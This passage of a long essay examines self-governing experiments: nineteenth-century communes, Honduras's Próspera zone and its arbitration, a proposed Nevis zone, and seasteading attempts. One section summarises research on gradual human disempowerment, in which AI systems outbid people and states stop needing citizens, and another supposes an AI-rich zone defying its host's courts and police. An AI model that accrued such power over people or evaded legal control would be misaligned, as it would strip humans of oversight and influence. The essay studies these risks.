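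The history of the Icarians, followers of the French socialist Étienne Cabet, is more mixed. Bureau of Public Secrets' *Communalism*, a history by the poet Kenneth Rexroth, describes how they took over a ready-built town at Nauvoo, Illinois, in 1849. Money from supporters in France covered their losses, which were shrinking by the early 1850s. The worst conflict came after their finances had improved. In December 1855 Cabet proposed a new constitution giving the president dictatorial powers. He also tried to forbid tobacco and impose his ideas about diet and sex. By the following summer members were fighting in the streets.

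A group of Icarians who had moved to Iowa was down to 35 people in 1863. The Civil War then raised demand for their crops, and they prospered for twelve years with little quarrelling. Rexroth suggests they were working too hard to quarrel. In the 1870s, with a good farm and decent houses, they split over whether members could keep private gardens and how many newcomers to admit. In this small set of cases, prosperity came with both peace and conflict. Richer kibbutzim did lose fewer members, but people may stay in a rich community and still fight over who runs it.

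### Which quarrels money can settle

Money helps most with problems that a purchase can solve. With enough of it, Brook Farm could have insured its building and New Harmony could have hired a dyer. Machines that did the chores would also end arguments about who had skipped them.

Abundance would have done less to settle disputes over status. When the Duke of Saxe-Weimar visited New Harmony in April 1826, he saw that the better-educated men kept to themselves and that the well-born women resented common labour. Machines could have taken over the women's work but could not have made the men mix with the farmers. Status depends on comparison, so a community can't give everyone more of it by getting richer.

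In disputes over doctrine and sex, wealth mainly makes it easier to separate. Owen had enough land to give the dissenters farms, and the Harmonists could afford to pay Müller's followers to leave. This supports the idea behind meta-utopia, that plenty allows people who disagree to live apart. But wealth doesn't help people who want to change the community they live in, such as a Harmonist who wanted to marry and stay in Economy.

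Children are a harder case because parents can't divide a child between two ways of life. Sarah Cox Thrall, who attended the boarding school at New Harmony, recalled seeing her parents only twice in two years. More money can solve some of these problems, as when kibbutzim enlarged members' homes so that children could sleep there, but it doesn't settle who should decide what a child learns.

Wealth can worsen disputes over who controls the property, because there is more to win. Paul Brown, one of Owen's fiercest critics at New Harmony, explains in *Twelve Months in New Harmony* (1827) that he had long believed common ownership to be the only fair way to live. He had not come to get rich, and a larger gift from Owen would not have satisfied him, because he objected to one man owning the town.

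### When nobody's work is needed

The Icarians' quarrel at Nauvoo also shows why members' work gave them some protection. Cabet's supporters went on strike in 1856, so the majority cut off their food and then expelled Cabet and about 170 others. The community lost many of its skilled workers, the mills stopped making a profit, and the remaining members soon had to leave Nauvoo.

If machines did all the work, a community would no longer lose output by expelling members. Suppose that 100 members each produce goods worth 100 and share them equally. If 60 of them expel the other 40, each of the 60 still gets 100, or less if the 40 had skills that nobody else has. Now suppose that machines produce the same 10,000 without any human work. After the expulsion, each of the 60 gets about 167. The majority gains by expelling people and would lose by admitting anyone new. This is a simple extrapolation,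 and affection or law might keep the majority from acting on its economic interest.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that people influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also less obviously, by being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI took over most of the work, that share could fall towards zero, and institutions would have much less reason to look after people.

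People could lose influence to AI without anyone planning it. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a government that refused to automate its army would fear its neighbours. People might become richer at first while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, which they call absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

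Redistribution might solve the economic problem and make the political one worse. A government funded by taxes on its citizens needs them to be productive. If it is funded by taxes from AI and pays its citizens, it no longer needs the people who depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden onto the state, which would gain economic power over its people just as they lost their economic influence on the government.

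*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, accepts that governments may lose their incentive to serve ordinary citizens but doubts that all humans would lose power. Wages may vanish, but the income will go to whoever owns the machines. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it heavily. A small group of people would therefore likely become very powerful, unless the AI systems pursue aims their owners didn't intend. According to the reply, the change will also probably be slow enough for people to understand it and respond as it happens.

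For most people, the distinction may make little difference. A member whose food depends on a founder's machines is vulnerable whether the founder or the software makes the decisions. Owners would also depend on the state, because ownership requires courts and police to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but that wouldn't help if work paid nothing. A slow change helps only if people can still act once they understand it, and strikes and tax revolts would lose force as AI took over more of the work.

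Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect, just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of losing their jobs and influence could therefore lead to mass movements and conflict well before AI could replace everyone. This makes a quiet decline less likely, but the movements could still lose. Their chances would probably be best while employers and governments still needed people.

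The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares future governments to those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and says that most people there live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens are comfortable but have little say in government. This makes the two countries a better warning about abundance than a poor country would be.

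The wider pattern is disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but its democratic institutions were much older than its oil industry. Even oil states have always needed people as soldiers, officials and engineers, so none of these countries is a full test of what would happen if a government didn't need its people.

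### Who owns the machines

If a founder owns the machines, the community can begin quickly and its members risk little. Owen paid for New Harmony and took most of the loss. But he decided who could buy or lease the land, and he chose badly at least once. William Taylor, who had pretended to share Owen's principles, obtained 1,500 acres and opened a distillery there against his wishes. Owen at least needed people to work in his mills, but a founder with fully automated farms would not need workers.

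Members can own the machines together or as individuals. Under common ownership, no member can sell a stake in the machines, but those who leave may get nothing and the last survivors may inherit everything, as they did at Economy. Individual shares protect people who leave, but if members can sell them, some will do so when they are short of money. After Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a few investors built up large holdings. Shares that pay an income for life and can't be sold would avoid this, but they would leave people unable to raise cash in an emergency.

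Economists have proposed something like this for whole countries under the name universal basic capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes one version, in which large companies would transfer part of their stock to a public fund and everyone would hold an equal share of the fund. Unlike a fixed basic income, the payments would grow as the total capital grew. The policy would also make wealth more equal, as well as incomes.

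A state could instead own the assets through a public investment fund (a sovereign wealth fund). *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites work by the economist Giacomo Corneo suggesting that such a fund could share returns on capital without the economic damage that very high income taxes cause. A national fund also spreads risk across many companies, which a village with one automated farm can't do. But a government that controls the fund can change the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut because residents had no automatic right to the money. Alaskans could at least vote against politicians who cut it.

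Members or a state might also own less than they think. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a Britain in which foreign companies own much of the AI. Output keeps rising, but part of it leaves the country as fees for using the AI. Companies can deduct these fees from their profits, so corporate tax collects little from them, and over time foreign owners acquire more of the country's capital. A robot tax also misses the fees. A measure that did capture them raised revenue of about 3.7% of output and restored the state's investment fund to 2.8 times yearly output. Direct payments to citizens reduced wealth inequality the most but did not rebuild the fund.

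These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but a small community would face the same problem. Its members could own their houses, fields and robots outright and still have to rent the software that ran them. The supplier could then raise the fee until it took most of what the machines produced, or switch everything off. To prevent this, the community would need a choice of suppliers or an AI model it could run on its own computers. Portable income from outside the community would also help, since neither the supplier nor the leaders could cut it off.

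People will find it easier to win such terms while others still need their work. *Position* similarly argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. At New Harmony, members moved into a town Owen already owned and only then began to discuss who should control it. They could still threaten to stop working, but members of a community that lived entirely off machines would not have that leverage.

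## Charter cities: self-rule by permission of a state

The founders of a charter city lose bargaining power once they have moved in, as New Harmony's members did with Robert Owen. Before they build, the host government will promise a great deal to get their money. Once they have built roads and towers that they can't take elsewhere, the government has less reason to keep its promises. The economist Raymond Vernon, who studied mining and oil companies abroad, called this the obsolescing bargain.

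### Why a state's promise is hard to believe

Paul Romer argued that many poor countries stay poor because of bad rules, and that a leader who announces better ones can't convince investors that they will last. He designed charter cities to solve this problem by having a foreign government with a good reputation bring in rules that already worked in its own country and guarantee them. In his 2009 talk, he imagined Canada running a new city at Guantánamo Bay with Cuba's agreement.

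An invented example shows why a guarantor might be necessary. Suppose a zone pays its host government 10 a year, and the government could gain a one-time 60 by taking the zone over. If the government values each year's payment at 90% of the one before, the payments are worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 in total. That is more than 60, so the government keeps its promise. Now suppose the government also has a one-in-five chance of losing office each year and doesn't value payments to its successors. Each payment is then worth only 72% of the one before (0.9 × 0.8), and the total falls to 10/(1 − 0.72), or about 36. The government now gains more by taking over the zone, unless somebody can threaten a penalty of at least about 24. If the government thinks it has an even chance of escaping the penalty, the penalty has to be about 49.

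A candidate who can win an election by promising to close the zone won't be put off by losing the zone's payments. A new parliament can usually repeal laws passed by an earlier one.

The guarantor also needs enough power to impose the penalty. Romer's favourite model was Hong Kong, which grew rich under British rule. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised to leave Hong Kong's system unchanged for fifty years after taking it back in 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that allowed it to suppress the opposition. Britain called this a breach of the treaty and offered to let many Hong Kong residents move to Britain, but it could not make China keep its promise.

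### Honduras tries twice

Romer first interested Madagascar's president, Marc Ravalomanana, who lost power in 2009 amid public anger over a plan to lease a huge area of farmland to a South Korean company. The Honduran Congress then created "special development regions" in 2011, two years after a coup, and Romer was to lead a commission that would ensure the project was run honestly. He withdrew in September 2012, when he learned that officials had signed an agreement with private investors without showing it to the commission. No foreign government had agreed to run the zones either, so both of the main safeguards in his design were missing.

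By then Hondurans had filed more than 50 legal challenges, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account hostile to the zones. In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck the law down. That December, Congress dismissed the four judges of the constitutional chamber who had ruled against the zones, but not the fifth, who had voted to uphold them. Tercera Información calls this a coup in all but name. Congress officially objected to a different ruling, on a law to purge the police, so the zones may not have been the only motive. But within weeks Congress amended the constitution to allow a new kind of zone, the ZEDE (the Spanish initials for employment and economic development zone). It passed a detailed law later in 2013, and in May 2014 the Supreme Court upheld the new arrangement.

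Much of what is known about the legal side comes from a later arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank Group body where foreign investors bring claims against states. According to ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), ZEDEs ran their own administration but remained under national law on matters such as defence, elections, passports and the application of justice. Two national authorities, a technical secretary and the Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices, oversaw them. The committee took the place of Romer's foreign guarantor, but the Honduran executive appointed its members. Opponents say the executive chose people loyal to Juan Orlando Hernández, the head of Congress who became president in 2014. An American court later convicted Hernández of drug trafficking, and President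 Trump pardoned him in 2025.

The best-known ZEDE is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Its founder, Erick Brimen, set up a Delaware company with his partners in August 2017 and applied for a zone on 29 December, with rights to 188 acres. The committee certified the zone the same day.

Próspera's charter gave it low taxes, a bill of rights, and its own police, prosecutors, intelligence service and prisons. Disputes in the zone, including those involving the zone's officials, would go by default to an arbitration centre that Brimen's company had incorporated in Texas with several American judges and legal scholars. The company also appointed four of the nine members of Próspera's council. Because decisions needed a two-thirds majority, those four could together block any rule change that residents' representatives wanted, which is a mild form of founder capture written into the charter.

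### Crawfish Rock and the repeal

Next to Próspera is Crawfish Rock, a village of a few hundred people, mostly English-speaking Black islanders who live from fishing and tourism. Many of them say they learned of the company's plans only in 2020, after building had begun. Their greatest fear was losing their land, because the ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate property for a zone. The company promised never to accept land taken that way, but villagers had only that promise to rely on. They had no vote on the zone, because the constitution required a local referendum only where the population was dense enough. Romer had wanted empty land so that nobody would have to live under rules they had not chosen. Próspera's land was nearly empty, but the company hoped to expand, and people lived on the land around it.

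The opposition spread far beyond Roatán. In 2021 many municipalities held public meetings and declared themselves free of ZEDEs, and the rector of the national university challenged the law in court. Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned against the zones, won the presidency that November. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law, with the support of the party that had created it. By then only three ZEDEs existed, and hardly any politician would defend them.

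Congress passed one decree repealing the ZEDE law, which took effect at once, and another that would have removed the zones from the constitution. The second decree required another vote in the next session, which never succeeded. The zones therefore had a basis in the constitution but no law to implement it for more than two years, until the Supreme Court settled the matter in September 2024. *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (Sarmiento, 2026) explains that the judges found that the framework breached unamendable articles of the constitution, on matters including territory and the justice system, and declared it void from the beginning.

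### Four layers of protection

Próspera's investors had legal protection in case Congress repealed the ZEDE law. The law would stay in force for existing investors for the period set in their agreements, and for at least ten years. In March 2021 the company signed such an agreement with the zone's technical secretary, and the two amended it on 18 November, ten days before the election that brought Castro to power. The agreement was to run until 2064 or until ten years after a repeal, whichever came first. It also drew on a treaty between Honduras and Kuwait, through clauses entitling American investors to any better treatment Honduras had given others.

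| Protection | Intended effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the constitution | Make the zones hard to abolish | The Supreme Court declared them void from the beginning |
| Ten-year clause in the ZEDE law | Keep the rules in force after a repeal | The same ruling covered the whole law |
| Stability agreement of 2021 | Bind the state by contract, possibly until 2064 | Honduras denies that it is binding |
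| Trade agreement with the United States and Central America (CAFTA-DR) | Let investors claim damages abroad | The case is still open |

The first two protections failed together because both depended on Honduran courts. A clause meant to survive repeal is useless if judges can rule that the law containing it was never valid. The third protection has the same weakness because the official who signed the agreement held a post created by that law. Only the trade agreement gives the decision to people Honduras can neither elect nor dismiss.

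The company asked for talks in June 2022 and gave notice of a claim in September, and Honduras seems not to have answered either letter. In December the company demanded about $10.8 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual GDP. Castro's government withdrew from ICSID in 2024, but that doesn't stop a case that has already begun.

Honduras first argued that the company should have tried Honduran courts before arbitration. It relied on a paragraph that its Congress had inserted between the last article and the signatures of the ICSID treaty when approving it in 1988. The arbitrators called this an uncommon way of announcing such a condition internationally and noted that Honduras had apparently not raised the condition in four earlier cases. They rejected the objection in February 2025.

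In January 2026 Honduras asked the arbitrators to split the case and rule on six further objections before hearing the rest. They refused on 19 March in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026). One objection was that Próspera had never been set up as the ZEDE law required, and the arbitrators thought they could not judge this separately from the main dispute. Four others would not have ended the whole case even if they had succeeded. The arbitrators added that the case had already lasted three years and that splitting it could make it far longer.

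By then Honduras had a new president, Nasry Asfura, from the party that had created the zones. On 6 March he signed the ICSID treaty again, saying that membership strengthened the country by giving investors the predictability they need (ICSID (2026)). The return took effect on 16 August, according to Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026). Critics quoted in IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* objected that the system puts foreign capital above the rights of citizens. A poor state with large debts can hardly avoid harm, because staying out frightens investors and rejoining exposes it to more claims.

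Despite the change of government, the zones "remain legally void" (Cruz, 2026, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*). Próspera kept operating, and in September 2026 it swore in its own "civil prosecutor". The state's lawyers at first considered talks (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*), but instead filed a criminal complaint against the new prosecutor and a second man linked to the zone for treason and usurping public office (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). The next day Próspera proposed a dialogue with the state (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*).

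Even a complete win in the arbitration would not restore the zone. Under CAFTA-DR, arbitrators can award money or order a state to return property, but the state can always pay instead of returning it. Arbitrators can't reopen Próspera's courts or give its police authority. The money is also uncertain. In October 2026 a different ICSID tribunal found that it had no power to hear a $460 million claim against Honduras by the Mexican company JLL Capital (Sarmiento (2026), in *Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital*). States that lose such cases sometimes delay payment for years.

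### Investors who had a contract, citizens who had no vote

The investors' case is that they followed a law the country's highest court had upheld, applied to the authority it named, and signed a contract with the official it empowered. They put money into land and buildings because the state had promised at least ten years' protection after any repeal. If a state can escape such a promise by declaring the law void from the start, no investor can safely rely on anything that state signs. Poor countries would suffer most, because they most need outsiders' trust.

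Citizens argue that nobody had the right to make this promise on their behalf. Congress had removed the judges who stood in its way, the villagers next door never voted, and the zone's technical secretary amended the contract only days before voters ousted the government. Flores (2026) argues in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, that the law punishes only the weak, since Próspera still operates after the Supreme Court struck down every rule it was based on. A guarantee until 2064 would have bound people who were not yet born when Brimen signed it.

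Investors and voters both have a point. Investors will believe a guarantee only if voters can't easily break it, and voters resent it for the same reason. The conflict is less severe if the people who will live under the guarantee approve it first, and if it covers what investors spend rather than all the profits they hoped to make.

On that test, the claim for $10.8 billion looks excessive. By the company's accounts, Próspera had attracted over $100 million by the mid-2020s, so the claim is perhaps a hundred times the money invested. The investors also took an obvious risk, since the court had struck down the first zones only five years before they applied. But a fair refund of what they spent would be hard to oppose, and ten years' notice is not an outrageous promise for a state to make.

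How much Próspera has built is disputed. Its figures for residents include "e-residents", who can register a business there without living on the island. The visible results are some offices, a resort and a 14-storey apartment tower, which are modest compared with its plans. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) describes it as tightening its hold on its territory despite the court rulings. The arbitrators planned to visit Roatán and the mainland city of La Ceiba in October to inspect the investments. Their findings would be better evidence than either side's claims about jobs and population.

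### What larger studies of zones can show

Próspera is one case, and there are too few charter cities to analyze statistically. Special economic zones are a larger group. A 2019 count by the UN's trade and development body found nearly 5,400 of them in 147 economies, almost half in China. Most offer lower taxes and simpler customs rules but leave courts and police to the state.

The results of special economic zones vary widely. Simon Alder, Lin Shao and Fabrizio Zilibotti followed Chinese cities from 1988 to 2010 and found that getting a national-level zone was associated with an increase of about 20% in a city's output. Officials may have picked cities that were about to grow anyway, but the result held in inland provinces, where they chose cities by administrative rank. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong studied 346 zones in 22 emerging countries, measuring economic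 activity by the brightness of the zones' lights at night in satellite images. They found that growth was hard to sustain, and that large zones and those near big cities did better. This puts charter cities at a disadvantage, because they often need a remote site to start on empty land.

These studies measure growth, not self-government, so they can't show whether a zone with its own courts would do better than one without. They do suggest that a zone can succeed with no legal protection against its host. The Chinese government could have closed Shenzhen, the country's most famous zone, at any time. It didn't, because national leaders had wanted the zone and local officials gained from its success. Dubai's financial centre does have its own English-language courts with foreign judges, but it has lasted since 2004 because Dubai's rulers created it for their own purposes.

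Honduras provides a very rough measure of the risk for zones that do need protection. Its first zone law lasted a little over a year and its second about eight and a half, so two laws ended in about ten years, a yearly risk of around 20%. That is higher than the 16% for secular communes in nineteenth-century America, though two laws in one country are far too few for a reliable estimate. A state that hosts many experiments under one law can also end them all by repealing it. When a commune closed, others nearby could carry on, but the 2022 repeal in Honduras removed the legal basis of all three ZEDEs on the same day, including two that had little to do with Próspera's quarrels.

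### Nevis

The newest proposal comes from Nevis, the smaller island of St Kitts and Nevis in the Caribbean. Under a $1 billion deal, two companies known together as Destiny and run by the Belgian Bitcoin investor Olivier Janssens would develop a tax-free zone of about 2,670 acres with its own security force and civil code. The zone would cover about 4% of the country, not the nearly 12% reported in ABC News' *Tiny Caribbean island turns to Bitcoin tycoon to help save its economy* (2026), which is its share of Nevis alone.

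Governments seem willing to sell land and tax breaks, but not the right to rule. According to *The island that gave America a founding father* (Grigera Naón, 2026), Janssens and another Bitcoin investor set out in 2017 to buy full sovereignty over a piece of land from a government short of cash. They said they had more than $100 million behind them, but no country is known to have accepted. The Nevis zone, by contrast, would remain under the national constitution and under local law on citizenship, immigration and justice. Praxis has also had to settle for less, since its site in Uruguay comes with no autonomy.

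The government wants the deal because it is losing its main source of income. Under pressure from the European Union, it is winding down a programme that sold citizenship to investors and once brought in more than a quarter of national output. Destiny would have to invest $250 million in the first five and a half years and pay the island's government $50 million by 2031. The government would also get 10% of net profits and $10,000 for each new home sold, and another 10% of profits would go into a jointly managed fund.

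Unlike Próspera, Destiny also proposes to pay its neighbours directly. Nevisians would share 5% of the zone's net profits. Until there are any, Janssens plans to give each of them $100 a month, or roughly $16 million a year for about 13,000 people. The payments would give residents a reason to defend the zone against a future government. But they would depend first on Janssens's generosity and then on how the company calculates its profits, so residents would do better with a fixed payment written into the contract.

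The process has already caused some of the resentment that sank the ZEDEs. Legislators passed the law authorising such zones in 2025 without public hearings, and some islanders say they have received offers for land they don't want to sell. The premier, Mark Brantley, replies that the bill went through the normal process, that all land sales will be voluntary, and that his government has published all 222 pages of the proposed agreement. That is much more openness than Hondurans got. The island's legislators were due to debate the deal on 30 November, with public consultations to follow. A referendum would delay the project by some months but make the agreement much harder for the next government to back out of.

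### Freedom cities

Rich countries have trouble making believable promises too. While campaigning in 2023, Donald Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. After he returned to office, a lobby group that included people from Próspera pressed for cities with lighter regulation in areas such as drug trials and nuclear reactors. No freedom city exists yet, but in 2025 the group's representatives described three ways to create one: agreements between states, federal zones created by Congress, and an executive order.

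An executive order would be the quickest of these routes but the least secure, because a president can sign one in a day and the next president can cancel it just as fast. An act of Congress is harder to pass and to repeal. An agreement between states would take longest, but no state could easily change it alone. A nuclear reactor takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, so its investors would need one of the slower, more secure routes. American courts are at least more independent than Honduran courts were in 2012, and might order compensation if a later government closed a zone.

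### Zones built around AI

Nobody has tested a charter city run largely with AI, so any conclusions about one are inferences from these cases. Próspera's experience suggests that a zone's legal protection lasts only as long as people in the host country support it or an outsider can enforce it. AI would probably make both the support and the enforcement harder to secure.

Zones usually win local support by creating jobs. If AI and robots did most of the work, a zone could prosper while employing hardly anyone from the nearest village, and the villagers would see only a rich enclave using their water and electricity. The zone would need to share its income instead, as Destiny proposes to do, through a payment that its founders could not cancel.

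National security would be a different obstacle to outside enforcement. In the arbitration, Honduras has invoked an exception in CAFTA-DR that lets states protect their "essential security". The arbitrators have yet to decide whether it applies, and it is hard to see how a resort and some offices threatened the nation. But the host of a zone with a data centre full of very capable AI could reasonably argue that the zone was too dangerous to leave under private control, and arbitrators might agree.

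Arbitration may also be too slow. Próspera filed its claim in December 2022, and the case was still pending almost four years later. If AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect, four years would bring roughly forty years of progress. Even if the investors won compensation, the city might be of no use to anyone by then.

A meta-utopia would need a much stronger enforcer than ICSID. Its communities would want their self-rule restored rather than compensation for losing it, so the federation would have to be able to overrule the states around them. Those states would be unlikely to agree unless they were protected too. A zone with better AI than its host might one day be able to ignore the host's courts and police, which Próspera could not do. People in neighbouring villages would then need a guarantee against the zone, and they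 would find its promises as hard to believe as investors found those of Honduras.

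## Seasteads: self-rule without a state's permission

Seasteaders hope to avoid bargaining with a host government by building on parts of the ocean that no state owns. Patri Friedman and Brad Taylor (2012), in *Seasteading: Competitive Governments on the Ocean*, argue that plans like charter cities are circular. People want new zones because governments make bad rules, but only those governments can create the zones, and they have little reason to give up power. Friedman and Taylor would rather rely on technology that opens up new places to live.

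### Why movable homes might improve government

Friedman and Taylor treat government as an industry with too little competition. Nobody can start a new country on land, because states claim all of it and rarely sell any. At sea, a group could start one for the price of a platform. Friedman and Taylor expected space on the first seasteads to cost about as much as space in a major American city. The ocean could give a meta-utopia the empty space that Ramsahoye finds missing on land.

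Moving to another country is also difficult, but a family with a floating house could tow it to a town with a different government. This would limit how much money a bad government could cost them. Suppose a town on land adds a tax of $5,000 a year to a house. At an interest rate of 5%, buyers will pay $100,000 less for the house, so the owner loses that much by staying or by selling. If the house floats, and moving it to an untaxed town costs $20,000, the tax will lower its price by no more than $20,000. A town that kept raising taxes would lose its houses, and a really bad government could end without a revolution because all its residents had left.

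Seasteading's best historical example is the Bajau Laut, a people of Southeast Asia who lived entirely on boats until the 1950s. Groups of five to fifty families moored together under the protection of a coastal lord, who kept slave raiders away in return for trade. If he treated them badly, they could sail up the coast to another lord, so they got decent terms even though people on land despised them. They still needed fresh water, firewood and a safe anchorage, but they kept their freedom because several lords could provide these.

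Lee (2010), in *The Problem with Seasteading*, objects that governments get their power from people's wish to stay near one another, not from the difficulty of moving buildings. Residents of a floating city would be no more willing to leave their friends than residents of Brooklyn are. Friedman and Taylor largely accept this. They expect movable houses to have only a minor effect, but think businesses would move more readily, which might keep taxes down for everyone else. Their later paper, *Entry Barriers and Competitive Governance* (2020), questions the usual view that free movement among existing governments is enough for competition.

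### The law of the sea

The sea is subject to more law than this theory might suggest. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the ocean by distance from the coast, measured in nautical miles (about 1.85 kilometres each).

| Zone | Distance from the coast | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles | The coastal state has full sovereignty, though foreign ships may pass through |
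| Contiguous zone | 12 to 24 | The coastal state may also act to protect its customs, tax, immigration and health laws |
| Exclusive economic zone | Up to 200 | The coastal state controls fish, oil and other resources, and decides who may build artificial islands and commercial structures |
| High seas | Beyond 200 | No state may claim sovereignty; each ship answers to its flag state, the country that registered it |

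Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an artificial island doesn't count as an island and has no territorial sea of its own, so nobody can create a country by building one. A ship without a flag has no state to protect it, and any navy may board it. Seasteaders can therefore choose which state's law they live under much more easily than they can escape state law altogether. The Dutch group Women on Waves uses this choice by sailing a clinic to countries that ban abortion and treating women outside their territorial waters.

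### Four attempts

In the early 1970s Michael Oliver, an American millionaire, tried to found a libertarian country in the Pacific. History News Network's *The Libertarian Dream Was Tried Here* describes how he gathered about 2,000 investors and looked for a government that would sell him an island. None would, so he chose the Minerva Reefs, submerged atolls about 480 kilometres south-west of Tonga's capital. He had sand dredged onto a reef, built a concrete platform and declared the Republic of Minerva in early 1972. The king of Tonga sailed out with a brass band and a small army of convicts, removed the flag and destroyed the platform, according to a book excerpt from PM Press (2022). Kook Science's *Republic of Minerva* dates the occupation of the two reefs to 19 and 21 June. Three months later the South Pacific Forum, a group of the region's governments, upheld Tonga's claim. Minerva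 never had a settled population, but governments worried about the precedent. Simpson (2021), in *Performing freedom*, quotes a British diplomat who feared that "every crackpot with an ounce of imagination" would follow.

The Seasteading Institute at first hoped to build in international waters, but from 2014 it looked for a host country. In January 2017 it signed a memorandum with the government of French Polynesia. Reason reports that the two sides agreed to study whether a floating island was feasible and to prepare a "special governing framework" for it. A new company, Blue Frontiers, planned an island of 7,500 square metres with up to 300 residents by 2020, according to PMI's *Making Waves*. itBoat put the cost at $10 million to $50 million.

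People near the proposed site in Tahiti feared losing access to their lagoon, and hundreds demonstrated. In February 2018 the government declared the deal void, saying that it had never been a legal document and had expired at the end of 2017 (RNZ's *French Polynesia sinks floating island project*). Blue Frontiers never built the island. The Seasteading Institute blames the failure on a small minority who spread misinformation and on a crash in cryptocurrency. The president whose government had signed the deal won re-election, so most voters may not have cared much about it. But the people who fished in the lagoon had the most to lose, like the villagers beside Próspera.

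In February 2019 the company Ocean Builders, without asking for permission, anchored an octagonal hut about 14 nautical miles off Phuket in Thailand. The hut was six metres wide and sat on a 20-metre steel spar. *How Two Seasteaders Wound Up Marked for Death* (Doherty, 2019) puts the cost at $150,000. The hut's only residents were Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner, Nadia Summergirl, who spent about two weeks there in total. Rüdiger Koch, the German engineer behind the project, brought their supplies by boat. They got internet from a phone tower on the nearest island, and their machine for making drinking water worked only in the last week. Ocean Builders planned to sell twenty more homes nearby.

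On 15 April the Thai navy filed a criminal charge against Elwartowski for endangering the country's sovereignty, an offence that carries the death penalty. Immigration police revoked his permission to stay, and officials shut the boatyard that had built the hut (The Phuket News, *Navy in motion to remove Phuket seastead*, 2019). The couple had already fled. A week later about 300 naval personnel came with three vessels to take the hut away (The Maritime Executive, *Thai Navy Tows Away "Seasteading" Platform*, 2019). Doherty estimates that the removal cost about $1 million, several times as much as the hut.

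The hut was outside Thailand's territorial sea but well inside its exclusive economic zone. Thailand therefore had a reasonable claim to regulate it, especially since the company meant to sell more. The charge alleged that the hut's two occupants had put part of Thailand under a foreign power, which seems much harder to justify. In its statement, the navy also warned against using loopholes to build permanent settlements at sea, which was probably its main concern.

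Friedman thought the team had misunderstood the law. In a post quoted in Doherty (2019), *Thai Government Takes Over Seastead Near the Thai Coast*, he wrote that even 200 miles from land there is no "magical realm of freedom". A vessel still needs a flag, and a fixed structure needs a coastal state's approval. Anyone with neither would have only the rights they could enforce themselves.

Ocean Builders moved to Panama and tried to follow the rules. In October 2020 it announced that it had bought a cruise ship, reportedly for $9.5 million. It named the ship Satoshi, after bitcoin's unknown inventor, and planned to anchor it off the coast as a home for 1,500 people. But it could not find adequate insurance. Cruise Industry News' *Crypto Cruise Ship Project Dead; Ship Sold for Scrap* (2020) quotes the company as saying the best offer it received was a $1 million premium for at most $5 million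 of cover. The company asked Panama to classify the ship as not seagoing, which would have exempted it from about 32 of 35 maritime treaties. Panama refused because the ship had an engine and a flag.

The chief executive explained in a letter quoted by Cruisington that without insurance the ship could not legally have a crew, and without a crew it would lose its safety rating and its flag. The company gave up in December, before any residents had moved in, and promised refunds. It announced that the ship would be scrapped, but a British cruise line bought it in 2021 and was using it for holiday cruises the next year. The ship itself was evidently insurable, and the Seasteading Institute's *How the Grinch Stole the Cruise Ship* confirms that the company had easily insured the voyage to Panama and had trouble only with a permanent mooring.

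No seastead outside a state's control is known to have had residents in 2025 or 2026. The closest case was Koch's 120-day stay in the underwater room of an Ocean Builders floating home just off the Panamanian coast, which ended on 24 January 2025 (Guinness World Records' *Longest time spent living in an underwater fixed habitat (male)*). Other people live at sea on residential cruise ships, which sail under national flags. The Maritime Executive's *Residential Cruising Poised for Growth* expects many more of these ships if current projects succeed. Their residents can lose their homes too. In November 2026, passengers on one such ship, the Villa Vie Odyssey, were stranded in Cambodia, and the ship was then seized in Singapore (Clausing (2026), in *After a "Forever Cruise" Stranded Passengers in Cambodia, the Promise—and Peril*).

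### How outsiders can end a seastead

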